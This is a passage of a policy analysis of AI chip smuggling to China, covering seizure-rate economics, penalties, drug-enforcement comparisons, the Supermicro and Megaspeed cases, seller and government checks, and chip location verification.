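The interception rate stays the same only if seizures grow as fast as the flow. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers moved 169,000 chips in 2024 and 280,000 in 2025:

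280,000 ÷ 169,000 = 1.66

Seizures therefore had to rise by 66 percent just to hold the seizure rate steady. Measured in computing power, they had to triple, because the average smuggled chip became much faster. Documented seizures grew by more than that, but from almost nothing.

If smuggling grew by another 66 percent in 2026, authorities would have needed to seize between 1,700 and 3,800 chips to match the 2025 seizure rate. Publicly reported seizures totaled about 1,300 by early December. Smuggling may well have grown more slowly, since several large operations were in trouble by then.

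Officers would have to seize far more chips to raise the seizure rate than to keep it level. The next table shows how many they would have to seize in a year to reach each rate if 280,000 chips still got through, and how many if 464,000 did, which is 66 percent more.

| Interception rate | Seizures needed if 280,000 get through | Seizures needed if 464,000 get through |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2,800 | 4,700 |
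| 5% | 14,700 | 24,400 |
| 10% | 31,100 | 51,600 |
| 20% | 70,000 | 116,000 |

Reaching 5 percent at the 2025 flow would take 6 to 15 times as many seizures as the public record contains for that year. This assumes that smugglers replace the chips they lose. If they could not, the flow would shrink as seizures rose, and fewer seizures would be needed.

### When smuggling stops paying

A smuggler pays for every chip sent but earns money only on those that arrive. Let c be the cost of buying and moving one chip, p its resale price in China, and q the probability that officers seize it. The expected profit on each chip sent is:

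(1 − q)p − c

This falls to zero when:

q = 1 − c/p

Two deals in Epoch AI's database come with both a maker's price and a resale price. Brokers reportedly sold about 4,800 chips that cost $180 million for $230 million, and about 2,000 chips that cost roughly $50 million for $103 million:

1 − 180/230 = about 22%

1 − 50/103 = about 51%

The first smuggler could lose up to 22 percent of shipments and still break even, and the second about half. Their resale prices are similar, at about $48,000 and $51,500 per chip. Most of the difference comes from the purchase prices, $37,500 and $25,000, though the $25,000 figure is approximate. The figures for both deals come from news reports, not from financial accounts or court judgments.

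The true break-even rates are probably somewhat lower, because the maker's price leaves out freight, bribes, warehouses and middlemen's cuts. If these costs add 5 percent to the purchase price, the break-even rates fall to 18 and 49 percent. Other reported markups give similar rates. A resale price 30 percent above cost gives 23 percent, and Epoch AI's general range of 1.5 to 2 times the maker's price gives 33 to 50 percent.

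All of these are at least 35 times the highest median estimate of the actual rate. At an interception rate of 0.5 percent, the $230 million deal loses $1.15 million in expected sales, which cuts its $50 million profit by about 2 percent.

The Taiwanese ring may have made a profit even after losing 43 percent of its servers. EconoTimes' *Taiwan Prosecutors Charge Eight Over Alleged Diversion of 130 Servers* describes as profit the $21.2 million that prosecutors attribute to the 74 resold servers. Prosecutors valued the 56 seized servers at $17.7 million, so the ring would still have been $3.5 million ahead. If the $21.2 million was instead the total buyers paid, as other coverage implies, the ring lost heavily.

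An average seizure rate can hide large differences between smugglers. Someone who has shipped through the same quiet warehouse for a year faces a lower risk than a newcomer. A small trader who puts everything into one pallet could go bankrupt if it is seized, and so may want a bigger margin even when such shipments are profitable on average. In some deals the Chinese customer pays in advance and bears the loss, but then offers less for the chips, so the smuggler's expected profit barely changes.

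### What a seizure rate does to the price

If sellers compete and can pass their losses on, the resale price settles where the chips that arrive pay for those that don't:

(1 − q)p = c, so p = c ÷ (1 − q)

Compared with no seizures, a seizure rate of q multiplies the price by 1/(1 − q). A 1 percent rate raises the price by about 1 percent, a 10 percent rate raises it by 11 percent, and a 50 percent rate doubles it. On a $250,000 server, a 1 percent rate adds about $2,500, which a buyer might not notice.

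How much seizures reduce supply depends on how strongly buyers respond to price, which nobody has measured for smuggled chips. If a 1 percent rise in price cuts purchases by 1 percent, a seizure rate of 0.5 percent would have reduced the 280,000 chips delivered in 2025 by about 1,400. Buyers with money and few alternatives would cut their purchases by less.

The formula also implies that seizures explain little of the markup. A seizure rate of 0.5 percent justifies a markup of 0.5 percent, but reported markups start at about 28 percent. The rest must come from other factors, such as middlemen, financing, scarcity, the chance that a supplier cheats, and the risk of prison.

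### Fines and prison

Punishment adds another expected cost. For a whole deal with purchase and transport cost C and resale revenue P, let s be the chance of punishment, F the fine, T the years in prison, and v the amount the smuggler would pay to avoid one year there. The break-even interception rate becomes:

q = 1 − (C + s(F + vT)) ÷ P

US export law allows up to 20 years in prison and a criminal fine of up to $1 million per violation. Those charged in the $300 million Earthmade Computer case of October 2026 face the same 20-year maximum (Uko, 2026, *California tech CEO arrested, faces up to 20 years in prison*). Prosecutors can add counts for smuggling and money laundering. BIS can also impose a civil penalty of about $374,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is higher.

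Sentences for illegally exporting electronics have been much shorter than 20 years. In 2021 a federal judge in Los Angeles sentenced Yi-Chi Shih, an electrical engineer, to 63 months and a $300,000 fine in a case over military-use chips sent to China. In 2024 a judge in New York gave Maxim Marchenko three years for helping to send military-grade displays to Russia. Neither case concerned AI chips, and both involved far less money than the recent cases, so judges may be harsher now.

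The table applies these penalties to the deal that cost $180 million and sold for $230 million. It assumes that the smuggler has a 25 percent chance of being punished and would pay $1 million to avoid each year in prison. The 25 percent figure is Epoch AI's detection rate, which overstates the chance of punishment because authorities detect many more schemes than they punish.

| Punishment | Expected cost | Break-even interception rate |
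|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 21.7% |
| 63 months and a $300,000 fine | $1.4 million | 21.1% |
| 20 years and a $1 million fine | $5.3 million | 19.5% |
| 20 years and a $360 million civil penalty, fully paid | $95 million | Below zero |

In the last row, the deal loses money even if every chip arrives. The law is therefore severe enough to deter large deals if the government can catch the organizers and collect the money, but often it can't. Dennis quotes the US attorney in Houston as calling Hsu's company a shell with "virtually no assets or resources". Many of the people who profit are also in places from which the United States cannot extradite them.

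The risk of prison deters small traders more than large ones. Someone who buys $2 million of servers and sells them for $2.6 million makes $600,000, less than the $1.4 million expected cost of a sentence like Shih's at the same odds. Even at a 5 percent chance of punishment, the expected cost would equal nearly half the profit. Sentences do not rise in proportion to the size of a scheme, so prison alone does little to discourage the large schemes that move most of the chips.

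David Peters, who heads export enforcement at BIS, wants higher financial penalties. In February 2026 testimony to a House subcommittee, he called the existing ones "not enough to punish and deter bad actors" (Peters, 2026). He contrasted the $374,000 figure with the roughly $1.2 million per violation that US law allows for arms exports. For AI chips, this difference matters only in small cases, because penalties can also reach twice the value of the transaction. That is already more than $1.2 million for transactions above $600,000, the price of two or three servers. In larger cases, a higher maximum would change little if the penalty falls on a shell company with few assets. It could matter more to a server maker or distributor with real assets.

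Hsu's figures also give a rough upper limit on what smugglers pay in fines. In fiscal year 2025, BIS enforcement generated $192 million in penalties, more than $81 million in forfeitures and $5 million in restitution, about $278 million in all. At Hsu's price, the 280,000 chips smuggled in 2025 would have cost $6.5 billion. The enforcement total is about 4 percent of that, but it includes the $95 million Cadence settlement and other cases unrelated to AI chips, so the average penalty per smuggled chip must have been well below 4 percent of the chip's cost.

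Punishment also comes slowly. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* lists 14 defendants in five US prosecutions. One of them, the Taiwanese broker Willy Sun, pleaded guilty to four counts in the Supermicro case in November 2026. He is due to be sentenced on September 8, 2027, more than two years after the alleged deliveries to China in the spring of 2025. Wally Liaw, a co-founder of Supermicro, has pleaded not guilty and is due in court in May 2027. Prosecutors say Steven Chang, a former manager, is still at large. Criminologists generally find that the likelihood of punishment deters people more than its severity, as Daniel Nagin concluded in a 2013 review. Fourteen defendants in about a year is few for a trade in which reporters had found at least 70 sellers by 2024.

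### The risks and prices model

Economists have studied this problem for much longer in illegal drug markets. In *Risks and Prices* (1986), Peter Reuter and Mark Kleiman argued that drug enforcement works mostly like a tax. Dealers charge enough to make up for the risks of arrest, prison, violence and losing their goods. Tougher enforcement raises the price, which reduces drug use only to the extent that buyers respond by buying less. The formulas above follow the same logic.

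Reuter and Kleiman were skeptical of seizures at the border because drugs are cheap to replace there. Suppose a kilogram costs a smuggler $2,000 abroad and sells for $100,000 on the street. If officers seize 20 percent, the smuggler has to send 1.25 kilograms for each kilogram that arrives. The extra quarter kilogram costs $500, or 0.5 percent of the street price. Most of the street price goes to dealers further down the chain for their risks and labor.

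Later research mostly supports this view. *Sealing the Borders* (1988), by Reuter, Gordon Crawford and Jonathan Cave, simulated a larger military role in stopping drug smuggling and found that even much better interdiction would barely reduce American cocaine use. US cocaine prices fell sharply during the 1980s even though seizures and prison sentences increased. Harold Pollack and Reuter (2014) reviewed the research and found little evidence that tougher enforcement raises drug prices, though they noted that there were few good studies. The UN Office on Drugs and Crime has estimated that authorities intercepted more than 40 percent of the world's cocaine in some years, yet cocaine has remained widely available.

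An important exception came in 1995, when the US government shut down two large suppliers of the chemicals used to make methamphetamine. Carlos Dobkin and Nancy Nicosia (2009) found that the drug's price tripled, its purity fell from 90 to 20 percent, and related hospital admissions dropped by half. But the price returned to normal within four months, and most other measures had nearly returned to their earlier levels within 18 months.

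### Where chips differ from drugs

The clearest difference between the chip and drug trades is the cost of replacing seized goods. A chip's purchase price was 78 percent of the resale price in the first reported deal and 49 percent in the second, compared with 2 percent in the cocaine example. Seizing 20 percent of shipments would therefore add costs equal to about 20 or 12 percent of the resale price for chips, compared with 0.5 percent for cocaine. Applied to chips, the findings of the drug literature therefore understate the effect of a high seizure rate. They are a better guide to the present, when the seizure rate is below 1 percent, because the effect of such a low rate is tiny in either market.

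Smugglers can probably replace seized chips by outbidding other buyers, even though Nvidia can't expand output as easily as farmers can plant more coca. Its output depends on a few factories that take years to expand. If a smuggler couldn't replace a seized chip, China would end up with one chip fewer. But the 280,000 chips that smugglers moved in 2025 were less than 5 percent of the more than six million that Nvidia expected to sell that year, so the shortage affected all buyers rather than smugglers in particular.

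Unlike a bag of cocaine, a seized server can often be traced to its first buyer through its serial numbers, and from there to other shipments, which makes the seizure worth more than the chips in it. Smugglers know this, and prosecutors in the Supermicro case allege that a recording from December 2025 shows Sun and others using a hair dryer to swap serial-number stickers the night before a US government inspection, according to EconoTimes. Numbers stored in the hardware are harder to change than stickers, but an inspector has to turn the machine on or connect to it to read them.

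Nvidia and a handful of server companies supply nearly all the restricted chips. This resembles the methamphetamine case, in which closing two suppliers did more to reduce supply than years of street arrests. But in both cases other suppliers can take over, and chip distributors and resellers far outnumber manufacturers.

Chips lose value as faster ones come out, whereas drugs keep most of their value in storage for months. If the resale price of chips fell by 30 percent a year, a delay of about eight months would eliminate the margin on the deal that cost $180 million, but the deal with the larger markup would still be profitable after a two-year delay. During a shortage, prices may fall more slowly or even rise, so detention is not always this costly.

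Chips last for years, unlike drugs, which are used up. A chip that got through in 2024 is probably still running, so China's stock of smuggled chips can grow even as the flow declines. By Epoch AI's median estimates, the stock was 660,000 H100 equivalents at the end of 2025. Another 480,000 in 2026 would bring it to 1.14 million. Halving the 2026 flow would leave the stock at 900,000, only 21 percent lower.

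### Delay and deterrence

A detention can hurt a smuggler even if officers eventually release the goods, because it ties up millions of dollars and the Chinese customer may cancel the order. Officers need less evidence to detain goods than to seize them, so they can detain goods more often.

Honest exporters bear the same cost. In Malaysia, for example, companies that want to move qualifying AI chips through the country, or are unsure whether their chips qualify, must submit an assessment form at least 30 days ahead (Popular AI, 2026, *Malaysia seized $12 million in AI servers*). If a chip loses 30 percent of its value a year, a 30-day wait costs about 3 percent of that value, or $7,500 on a $250,000 server. Companies can avoid most of that loss by applying early, but smugglers can also avoid it by ignoring the form, unless an officer inspects the shipment.

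The most direct evidence on whether seizures deter smugglers also comes from Malaysia. Customs believes the syndicate that lost 72 servers in June was also behind the October shipment. If so, losing $13 million of servers did not stop it from sending another $12 million worth through the same airport zone four months later. Popular AI reports that all 30 of the October servers traveled under a single air waybill. Smugglers who expected frequent inspections would probably have split them up. Customs had made no arrests by October 28, so the syndicate had apparently lost only goods.

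This is one syndicate, and customs has not proved that it was behind both shipments. It is too early for a fair test of deterrence, which would measure smuggling after arrests and convictions. Most of the large US cases became public after November 2025, and no estimates of smuggling in 2026 have been published yet. The 66 percent growth between 2024 and 2025 is therefore weak evidence about whether prosecution works.

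Legal risk can also affect companies that no one has charged. *Malaysia says it is working with S'pore, US to curb chip smuggling* (Teoh, 2026) reports that banking executives said in November 2026 that lenders had held up about half of all financing deals for planned Malaysian data centers. The industry then faced both the smuggling investigations and the prospect of tighter US controls. A bank that refuses to finance a suspicious data center may keep more chips from smugglers than an airport search could, but it may also refuse many legitimate projects. It is unclear how many of the stalled projects would have served Chinese customers.

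### Substitutes for smuggled chips

Even a large cut in smuggling would reduce China's computing power by less than the stopped chips would have provided, because buyers have other sources. ChinaTalk estimated how much computing power each source had provided by early 2026.

| Source | H100e, median | 90% range | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1.8 million | 36% |
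| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million | 32% |
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 | 16% |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1.3 million | 16% |

Suppose enforcement stops 48,000 H100e, or 10 percent of the 2025 flow, and buyers replace half of that from other sources. China's total of 2.8 million H100e would then be 24,000 lower, a reduction of less than 1 percent. Some buyers would lose more than this average suggests, since smuggled Blackwells are faster than anything China makes or can legally import.

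Legal imports are probably the closest substitute for smuggled chips. Chinese companies bought almost $18 billion of H20s before the license requirement of April 2025, and Epoch AI notes that demand for smuggled chips seemed to fall when Washington eased its restrictions in July. China then imposed its own restrictions on the H20, so the comparison covers only a short period.

The H200 could have provided a longer test. Gerut reports that in March 2026 Nvidia's chief executive said the company was starting up H200 production for Chinese customers, but Nvidia had stopped shipping the chips to China by mid-November. Buyers who were counting on licensed H200s now have more reason to look for smuggled ones. For enforcement officers, a decision in Beijing or Washington about legal sales can therefore matter more than a year of many airport seizures. But selling chips legally to reduce smuggling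 would still give China the computing power that the controls are meant to deny it.

Huawei's Ascend 910B and 910C chips account for about 700,000 of the 904,000 H100e made in China. These figures are based on specifications, and ChinaTalk doubts that the chips perform that well in use. Adapting software written for Nvidia's chips to run on Huawei's also takes work. Chinese factories cannot quickly raise output when smuggled chips become scarce, so Huawei's chips are a weaker substitute within a single year than over several.

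Renting is the largest source, and the US rule of November 2026 now requires licenses for large-scale renting. The rule also requires licenses for shipments to Malaysia and four other countries, which should make some smuggling harder. In the Los Angeles case, according to EconoTimes, the servers left with paperwork that looked valid, for countries to which shipments did not need a license at the time.

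But if the rule makes renting harder, it will also increase demand for smuggled chips. Suppose Chinese companies lose about 205,000 H100e, a fifth of their rented computing power, and try to replace a quarter of that with smuggled chips. Demand would rise by about 51,000 H100e, more than 20 times the highest estimate of seizures in 2026. Smugglers might not find that many chips, in which case the price in China would rise, and so would the seizure rate needed to make smuggling unprofitable.

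The rule's exemption for buyers with US headquarters may weaken both effects. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026) reports that a CBS News investigation found some US-based companies with Chinese owners had leased or sold advanced chips to companies in Southeast Asia. Whether such companies qualify depends on how BIS treats their ownership and whether the exporter learns who owns them. If they qualify, Chinese customers could keep renting through them, and fewer would need a smuggler.

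## Investigating large buyers and their suppliers

Instead of searching cargo, investigators can look for the few companies that buy AI chips in bulk and get their suppliers to stop selling to them. Prosecutors allege that in the spring of 2025, one group sent $510 million worth of servers to China in about three weeks. At $250,000 per server, that is about 2,040 servers in total, or about 5,400 chips a week. Cutting the group off a week earlier could have kept more chips out of China than all documented seizures since January 2024, which total 2,300 to 3,800 chips.

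Such a buyer is hard to tell from a real data center company. If the charges in the largest known case are accurate, the seller's own checks, a hold on sales and a government inspection all failed, at least for a time.

### How concentrated the known cases are

In Epoch AI's list of alleged smuggling, the 89 percent share of the two largest cases breaks down as follows.

| Alleged case | Chips | H100e | Share of H100e |
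|---|---|---|---|
| Supermicro employees | 80,000 | 141,000 | 50% |
| Megaspeed | 50,000 | 111,000 | 39% |
| Aperia, a Singaporean cloud company | 10,000 | 10,000 | 4% |
| Nine other cases | about 18,000 | about 18,000 | 7% |

The Megaspeed figure is the less well supported of the two largest because it comes from press reports of missing chips rather than an indictment. But leaving it out hardly changes the pattern, since the Supermicro case would then make up 82 percent of the remaining total.

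A bigger problem is that large schemes are easier to notice. A company that buys 50,000 chips leaves invoices, import records and data center contracts, while a trader with two servers may leave almost nothing. Suppose investigators and reporters learn of 80 percent of the chips that large schemes move, but only 10 percent of those that small schemes move:

Large schemes: 252,000 ÷ 0.8 = 315,000 H100e

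Small schemes: 30,000 ÷ 0.1 = 300,000 H100e

The large schemes' share would then fall from 89 percent to 51 percent. The total of 615,000 is close to Epoch AI's median estimate of 660,000, so the known cases are compatible with small schemes carrying half of the computing power. They are also compatible with several more schemes the size of Megaspeed remaining hidden. Investigating large buyers makes sense either way, but it could accomplish much less if small schemes carry half of the computing power.

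### The Supermicro case

The case concerns Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, co-founder and former board member of Supermicro, a California company that builds servers around Nvidia's chips; Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a sales manager in its Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, a contractor. Supermicro is not a defendant. According to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026), prosecutors say the scheme began around October 2023, the month BIS extended its export controls to the A800 and H800 chips.

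Liaw and Chang allegedly told executives at a Southeast Asian front company, which the indictment calls Company-1, to order servers with restricted chips. The servers, often assembled in the United States, went first to Supermicro's facilities in Taiwan and then to Company-1, according to eWeek's *Super Micro Execs Charged in $2.5B Scheme to Ship Nvidia AI Servers*. A logistics firm then repacked them in unmarked boxes and sent them to China.

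Company-1 bought $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. Prosecutors say $510 million worth of them went to China between late April and mid-May 2025, which works out to about 97 servers a day. Malaysian customs found 102 servers in its two airport seizures in 2026.

American customs officers could have inspected many of these servers, since they left from US territory. But an officer who opened a box would probably have found what the papers described, a Supermicro server on its way to a Supermicro facility, because the false claim was about who would use it.

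Someone at the supplier could have tested that claim with a question about electricity. Epoch AI puts the purchases at about 80,000 chips, half of them B200s, which would fill 10,000 servers. A server with eight H200s draws roughly 10 kilowatts at full load, and one with eight B200s about 14:

10,000 servers × 12 kilowatts = 120 megawatts

Cooling would add to the power demand. A data center of this size needs a grid connection and a power contract that a supplier can ask to see. The indictment alleges that Company-1 had no capacity to store or use the quantities it was buying.

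BIS put a hold on Supermicro's shipments to Company-1 well before the indictment. Prosecutors say that in December 2025 a Commerce Department officer came to inspect servers that Company-1 supposedly had in storage. The servers had already gone to China. Sun allegedly helped set up non-working "dummy" servers in their place and made false statements to the officer.

Prosecutors unsealed the indictment on March 19, 2026. Agents arrested Liaw and Sun that day, while Chang remained a fugitive, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*.

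The case has produced one conviction so far. Sun pleaded guilty in Manhattan on October 8, 2026, to counts covering export control violations, smuggling, defrauding the United States and obstruction of justice. He did so under a deal with prosecutors (Constantin, 2026, *Super Micro case fixer pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*). Such deals often include a promise to testify, though nobody has said publicly that this one does.

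The case has not gone to trial. Liaw has pleaded not guilty, and sources disagree on his trial date. Patel (2026), in *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case*, reports that the trial moved from November 2026 to March 2027 after Liaw's lawyer disclosed a grand jury subpoena to Supermicro. EconoTimes gives the date as May 2027.

Shuwei "Sam" Shao, the defendant prosecutors added on December 8, 2026, is a Chinese citizen who owns several companies. One of them develops components for Chinese missile and radar systems, according to *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026), an AFP report in The Korea Times. Shao allegedly used his companies to hide that his server orders were for Megaspeed and for customers in China, some with ties to the Chinese military. The government describes him as a fugitive.

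Supermicro dismissed Sun and cut ties with the other two men in 2026. In August it said its current senior leaders had not known about the scheme. After the new indictment, it said it had long since barred dealings with Megaspeed, according to DIGITIMES's *美超微回應AI伺服器轉運案 強調早已禁止與Megaspeed交易* (2026).

### The Megaspeed case

Megaspeed, founded in 2023, had imported at least $4.6 billion worth of Nvidia hardware by November 2025. In its first count, Nvidia could not find about 50,000 of the chips, or 37 percent. A chip can be missing from a count because it is in a warehouse or on its way to a customer, so the gap does not prove smuggling. Nvidia says it has since found substantially all of them.

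Epoch AI had treated Megaspeed and Company-1 as separate because Megaspeed reportedly bought directly from Nvidia and from another server maker, Aivres. Inquisitr's *US charges Chinese executive Shuwei Shao with conspiring to send Nvidia servers* (2026) gives the most detailed account of the connection that prosecutors alleged in December. Inquisitr produces its articles with AI tools, and this one draws on the Justice Department and the Associated Press, so the details deserve some caution.

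According to that account, Supermicro stopped dealing with Megaspeed around late February 2025, and Sun told Liaw that Megaspeed could not pass the company's compliance checks. Liaw then allegedly asked Sun to have a Japanese company order more than 1,000 servers on Shao's behalf, and wrote in a text message that the real buyer was Megaspeed. At eight chips per server, the order was for at least 8,000 chips. It is not clear how many Supermicro delivered.

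Nvidia put Megaspeed on its own no-sell list in June. Prosecutors say Liaw was still seeking orders from Shao in July, asking, "Boss, can you quickly order 256 servers?"

None of this settles what happened to the 50,000 missing chips. The charges concern servers that Shao helped to buy, some or all of which may never have been in Megaspeed's own import figures. If they were separate purchases, Megaspeed's total could be higher than Epoch AI assumed.

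Megaspeed says it is conducting an internal inquiry and that its business is "legitimate and lawful". The December indictment charges Liaw, Chang and Shao, but not the company. It does not name Alice Huang, who led Megaspeed until 2025, or accuse her of wrongdoing, although it refers to an "Owner-1" who seems to match her description.

Nvidia's position has been a little inconsistent. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that Megaspeed did not divert chips to China (Stanciuc, 2026, *Jensen Huang tells Congress ‘national security must set the boundaries’*). Inquisitr reports that he told lawmakers the same week that Nvidia had not developed evidence of diversion and that he would "get to the bottom" of the question, a weaker claim that leaves open whether diversion occurred.

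Jensen Huang's word also carries less weight here than it would for another customer, because he had an undisclosed personal relationship with Alice Huang. *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026) records senators asking him about it on December 3. The attorney general has said that the Justice Department has no evidence that he broke the law, but the chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee accused him of willful blindness to national security risks, according to CBS News' *Jensen Huang's testimony showed "willful blindness" over national security risks*. An outside count by people whom neither Nvidia nor Megaspeed chooses would be better evidence than any of these statements.

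### Checks by sellers

The first people who can stop a large front company are the salespeople and compliance staff who handle its order. They know the quantity, the price and the person paying before any box reaches an airport. A careful check goes roughly as follows:

1. Find out who owns the buyer, where its parent company has its headquarters and when it was founded.
2. Ask who will use the chips and at what address.
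3. Confirm that the site exists and has enough space, power and cooling for the order.
4. Compare the payer with the buyer, since money from an unrelated company in Hong Kong suggests a different customer.
5. Visit the site after delivery and compare the serial numbers with the invoice.

In May 2025 BIS published guidance along these lines, listed in its annual report as *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits*. The guidance creates no new duties, but it makes it harder for sellers to claim ignorance, because under the export rules a seller who deliberately ignores warning signs can count as knowing about a violation. BIS also issued a binding rule on due diligence in January 2025, but it deals mostly with factories that make chips for outside designers and does little about resellers of finished Nvidia servers.

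These checks sometimes work. In *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged with Conspiring to Smuggle*, the U.S. Department of Justice alleges that Stanley Yi Zheng, Matthew Kelly and Tommy Shad English sought restricted chips from a California hardware company for shipment to China through Thailand. This appears to be the case in which compliance checks blocked an order for 750 servers, 600 of them restricted. Nvidia told CRN that the would-be smugglers "failed to clear our diligence process" (*US Indicts Three In Second Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Case*). At eight chips each, the restricted servers would have held 4,800 chips, again more than all documented seizures.

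That success reveals little about how often the checks fail, because a company doesn't learn about the buyers it misses. Alan Hao Hsu got 60 boards from Lenovo by naming a false end user. A site visit also can't show where the servers will be a month later. In another of Epoch AI's cases, a broker who called himself William arranged a $120 million order, large enough to trigger a mandatory site inspection by Nvidia. Epoch AI lists the order's 2,400 chips as diverted and leaves out attempts known to have failed, so the inspection presumably did not prevent the diversion.

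The Supermicro charges describe a harder problem. The company says it "maintains a robust compliance program", according to a CNN report carried by KEYT, and its compliance staff did apparently reject Megaspeed. But a co-founder who sat on the board allegedly found a way around them, and few compliance officers can overrule someone in that position.

Sellers also have a financial reason not to question buyers too closely. A server maker that turns away a $100 million order loses the revenue whether or not the buyer was a smuggler, and a competitor may accept the order. A penalty changes the decision only if the company expects investigators to trace the servers back to it.

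### Holds on sales

When a buyer looks suspicious, a seller can stop its own shipments, Nvidia can refuse to supply chips for that buyer's servers, or BIS can require licenses for sales to the buyer. BIS can notify particular companies of this requirement by letter, or it can put the buyer on the Entity List, a public list of firms that suppliers need a license to send most or all goods covered by US export rules. A letter is faster and less public, but it binds only the companies that receive it.

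At the pace prosecutors describe for the spring of 2025, each week of delay let through another $170 million in servers. A timely hold on a buyer that large would stop more than inspecting individual shipments could. A hold also needs less proof than a prosecution and can start while investigators are still gathering evidence.

A hold on one buyer does little if the people behind it can order under another name. Supermicro's hold on Megaspeed allegedly lasted a few weeks or months before Liaw turned to the Japanese company. Supermicro acted in February and Nvidia in June, so a buyer that one supplier had rejected could try others for about four months. Suppliers are often reluctant to share information about holds because it concerns their customers and might be wrong. BIS could act as a clearinghouse by telling every major server maker about a hold on the same day.

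To make a hold last, investigators also have to identify who is paying. Prosecutors say Shao financed the servers for Megaspeed and its customers. A new front company can have a new name, address and director, but someone still has to provide tens of millions of dollars, and that person is harder to replace. A supplier who asks where the money comes from may therefore catch a new front company that would pass every other check.

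A hold can also hurt a legitimate company. An operator that has signed a power contract and hired staff loses money every week its servers are late, and BIS may be unable to tell it why. This is a reason to review holds quickly, starting with the electricity and the serial numbers.

### End-use checks

Like sellers, the government visits buyers, in what are called end-use checks. In a pre-license check, officials look at the buyer before deciding on a license. In a post-shipment verification, they visit afterwards to see whether the goods are there and whether the buyer is using them as promised. The Bureau of Industry and Security completed 1,840 checks in 73 countries in fiscal year 2025, an average of about 25 per country. Only 54 took place before shipment. The bureau's export control officers at US embassies and consulates carried out about 88 percent of all the checks.

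Those totals include everything BIS controls, and BIS does not publish how many concerned AI chips. The small number of checks before shipment matters because BIS can do a pre-license check only after it receives a license application. For many sales to Malaysia or Singapore, it had no application to review until the November 2026 rule. The rule gives officials a chance to visit a large buyer before the chips leave the seller.

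A verification after shipment has several steps. Specialists in Washington go through shipping records, licenses and intelligence reports and select a shipment. An export control officer then visits the buyer and reports back. The specialist gives the check one of three ratings:

- **Favorable**, if the buyer is complying with the license and the rules.
- **Unfavorable**, if the officer found signs of diversion or another violation.
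- **Unverified**, if the officer could not complete the check, for example because the buyer refused access or nobody could find the goods.

If a company gets either of the two bad ratings, the specialist should put it on a watch list, refer it to BIS's agents for investigation, or do both.

In June 2026 the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General reported that this process often broke down for China and Hong Kong. BIS selected 174 of 1,786,369 exports for verification in fiscal year 2024, or about one in 10,300. It had selected 62 in 2022 and 238 in 2023.

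The ratio makes coverage look worse than it is, since most exports to China are ordinary goods that nobody needs to verify. It is also a poor measure of the effort against chip smuggling, since a verification in Shenzhen would not find a server listed in its paperwork as being in Kuala Lumpur.

The audit's findings on follow-up are more worrying. Of the 642 verifications that BIS had approved over five years, 99 were still open. The auditors found that:

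- officers had never carried out 23 of them, on goods worth about $1.75 million;
- the other 76 had missed BIS's deadlines for closing a case, which are 10 days after a favorable result and 5 days after a bad one;
- half of those 76 had been open for more than a year;
- specialists had failed to open an investigation after 5 checks, and to put Chinese companies on the watch list after 13.

The goods behind the 23 missed checks were worth about as much as seven AI servers, so BIS probably did not miss a large chip scheme. But a Chinese company that failed a check could keep buying without extra scrutiny because its failure had not reached the watch list. BIS managers learned of the backlog from the auditors. The agency's case system could not alert anyone to an overdue check, so supervisors had to open each record by hand to find one. BIS accepted both of the auditors' recommendations, which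 call for regular monitoring by supervisors and reports to the head of export enforcement.

Access is a separate obstacle in China, where American officers can't make a visit unless the commerce ministry agrees. Officials in Singapore and Malaysia are usually more cooperative. In the ALX Solutions case, an officer exposed a false customer by checking an address in Singapore, without searching any cargo.

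### Inspections that are harder to fool

An inspector does not need to count every server at a large site. Suppose the seller provides a full list of serial numbers, and the inspector picks ten at random on arrival and asks to see those machines. If 37 percent of the servers are gone, as the first count at Megaspeed suggested, the chance that all ten are there is:

0.63¹⁰ = about 1%

The inspector would find at least one missing server 99 times out of 100. If only a tenth were missing, the inspector would have to check 29 serial numbers for a 95 percent chance of finding a missing one. An inspector could check either number in a day at one site, but a company with eight sites would have to account for its servers at all of them at once. Otherwise, it could move servers between sites ahead of the inspector.

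This works only if the inspector can recognize the right machine. Prosecutors say Sun's group swapped the stickers before the December 2025 inspection, so the inspector should turn each machine on and read the numbers stored in its hardware. If the owner says the servers are in storage and cannot run, that should itself raise suspicion, because $250,000 machines left in boxes earn nothing and lose value.

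Investigators can also check electricity records, which can't be faked with stickers. A hall of dummy servers draws almost no power, and the utility's bills cover the months between visits too. However, investigators can't tell from the bills which chips are in use, and a large operator could be running other hardware.

### Location verification

Location verification would let a chip answer the inspector's question remotely. Asher Brass and Onni Aarne described one method in *Location Verification for AI Chips* (2024), for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. A trusted computer at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a random number. The chip signs it with a secret key stored in its hardware and sends it back. The signature identifies the chip, and the time the reply takes limits how far away it can be:

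maximum distance = signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

Signals travel through optical fiber at about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so a chip can be at most about 100 kilometers away for each millisecond of round-trip time. Suppose a landmark in Singapore gets a reply in 3 milliseconds from a chip that should be in Johor, just across the border in Malaysia. The chip must be within about 300 kilometers of the landmark, so it cannot be in Shenzhen, some 2,600 kilometers away, because a reply from there would take at least 26 milliseconds.

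Network delays, such as those from congestion, can make a chip seem farther away than it is, but no signal can travel faster than physics permits, so a quick reply is strong evidence that the chip is nearby. The method works less well over short distances. Taiwan is about 130 kilometers from mainland China at the narrowest point, which adds only 1.3 milliseconds to the reply time, and ordinary delays could easily hide that.

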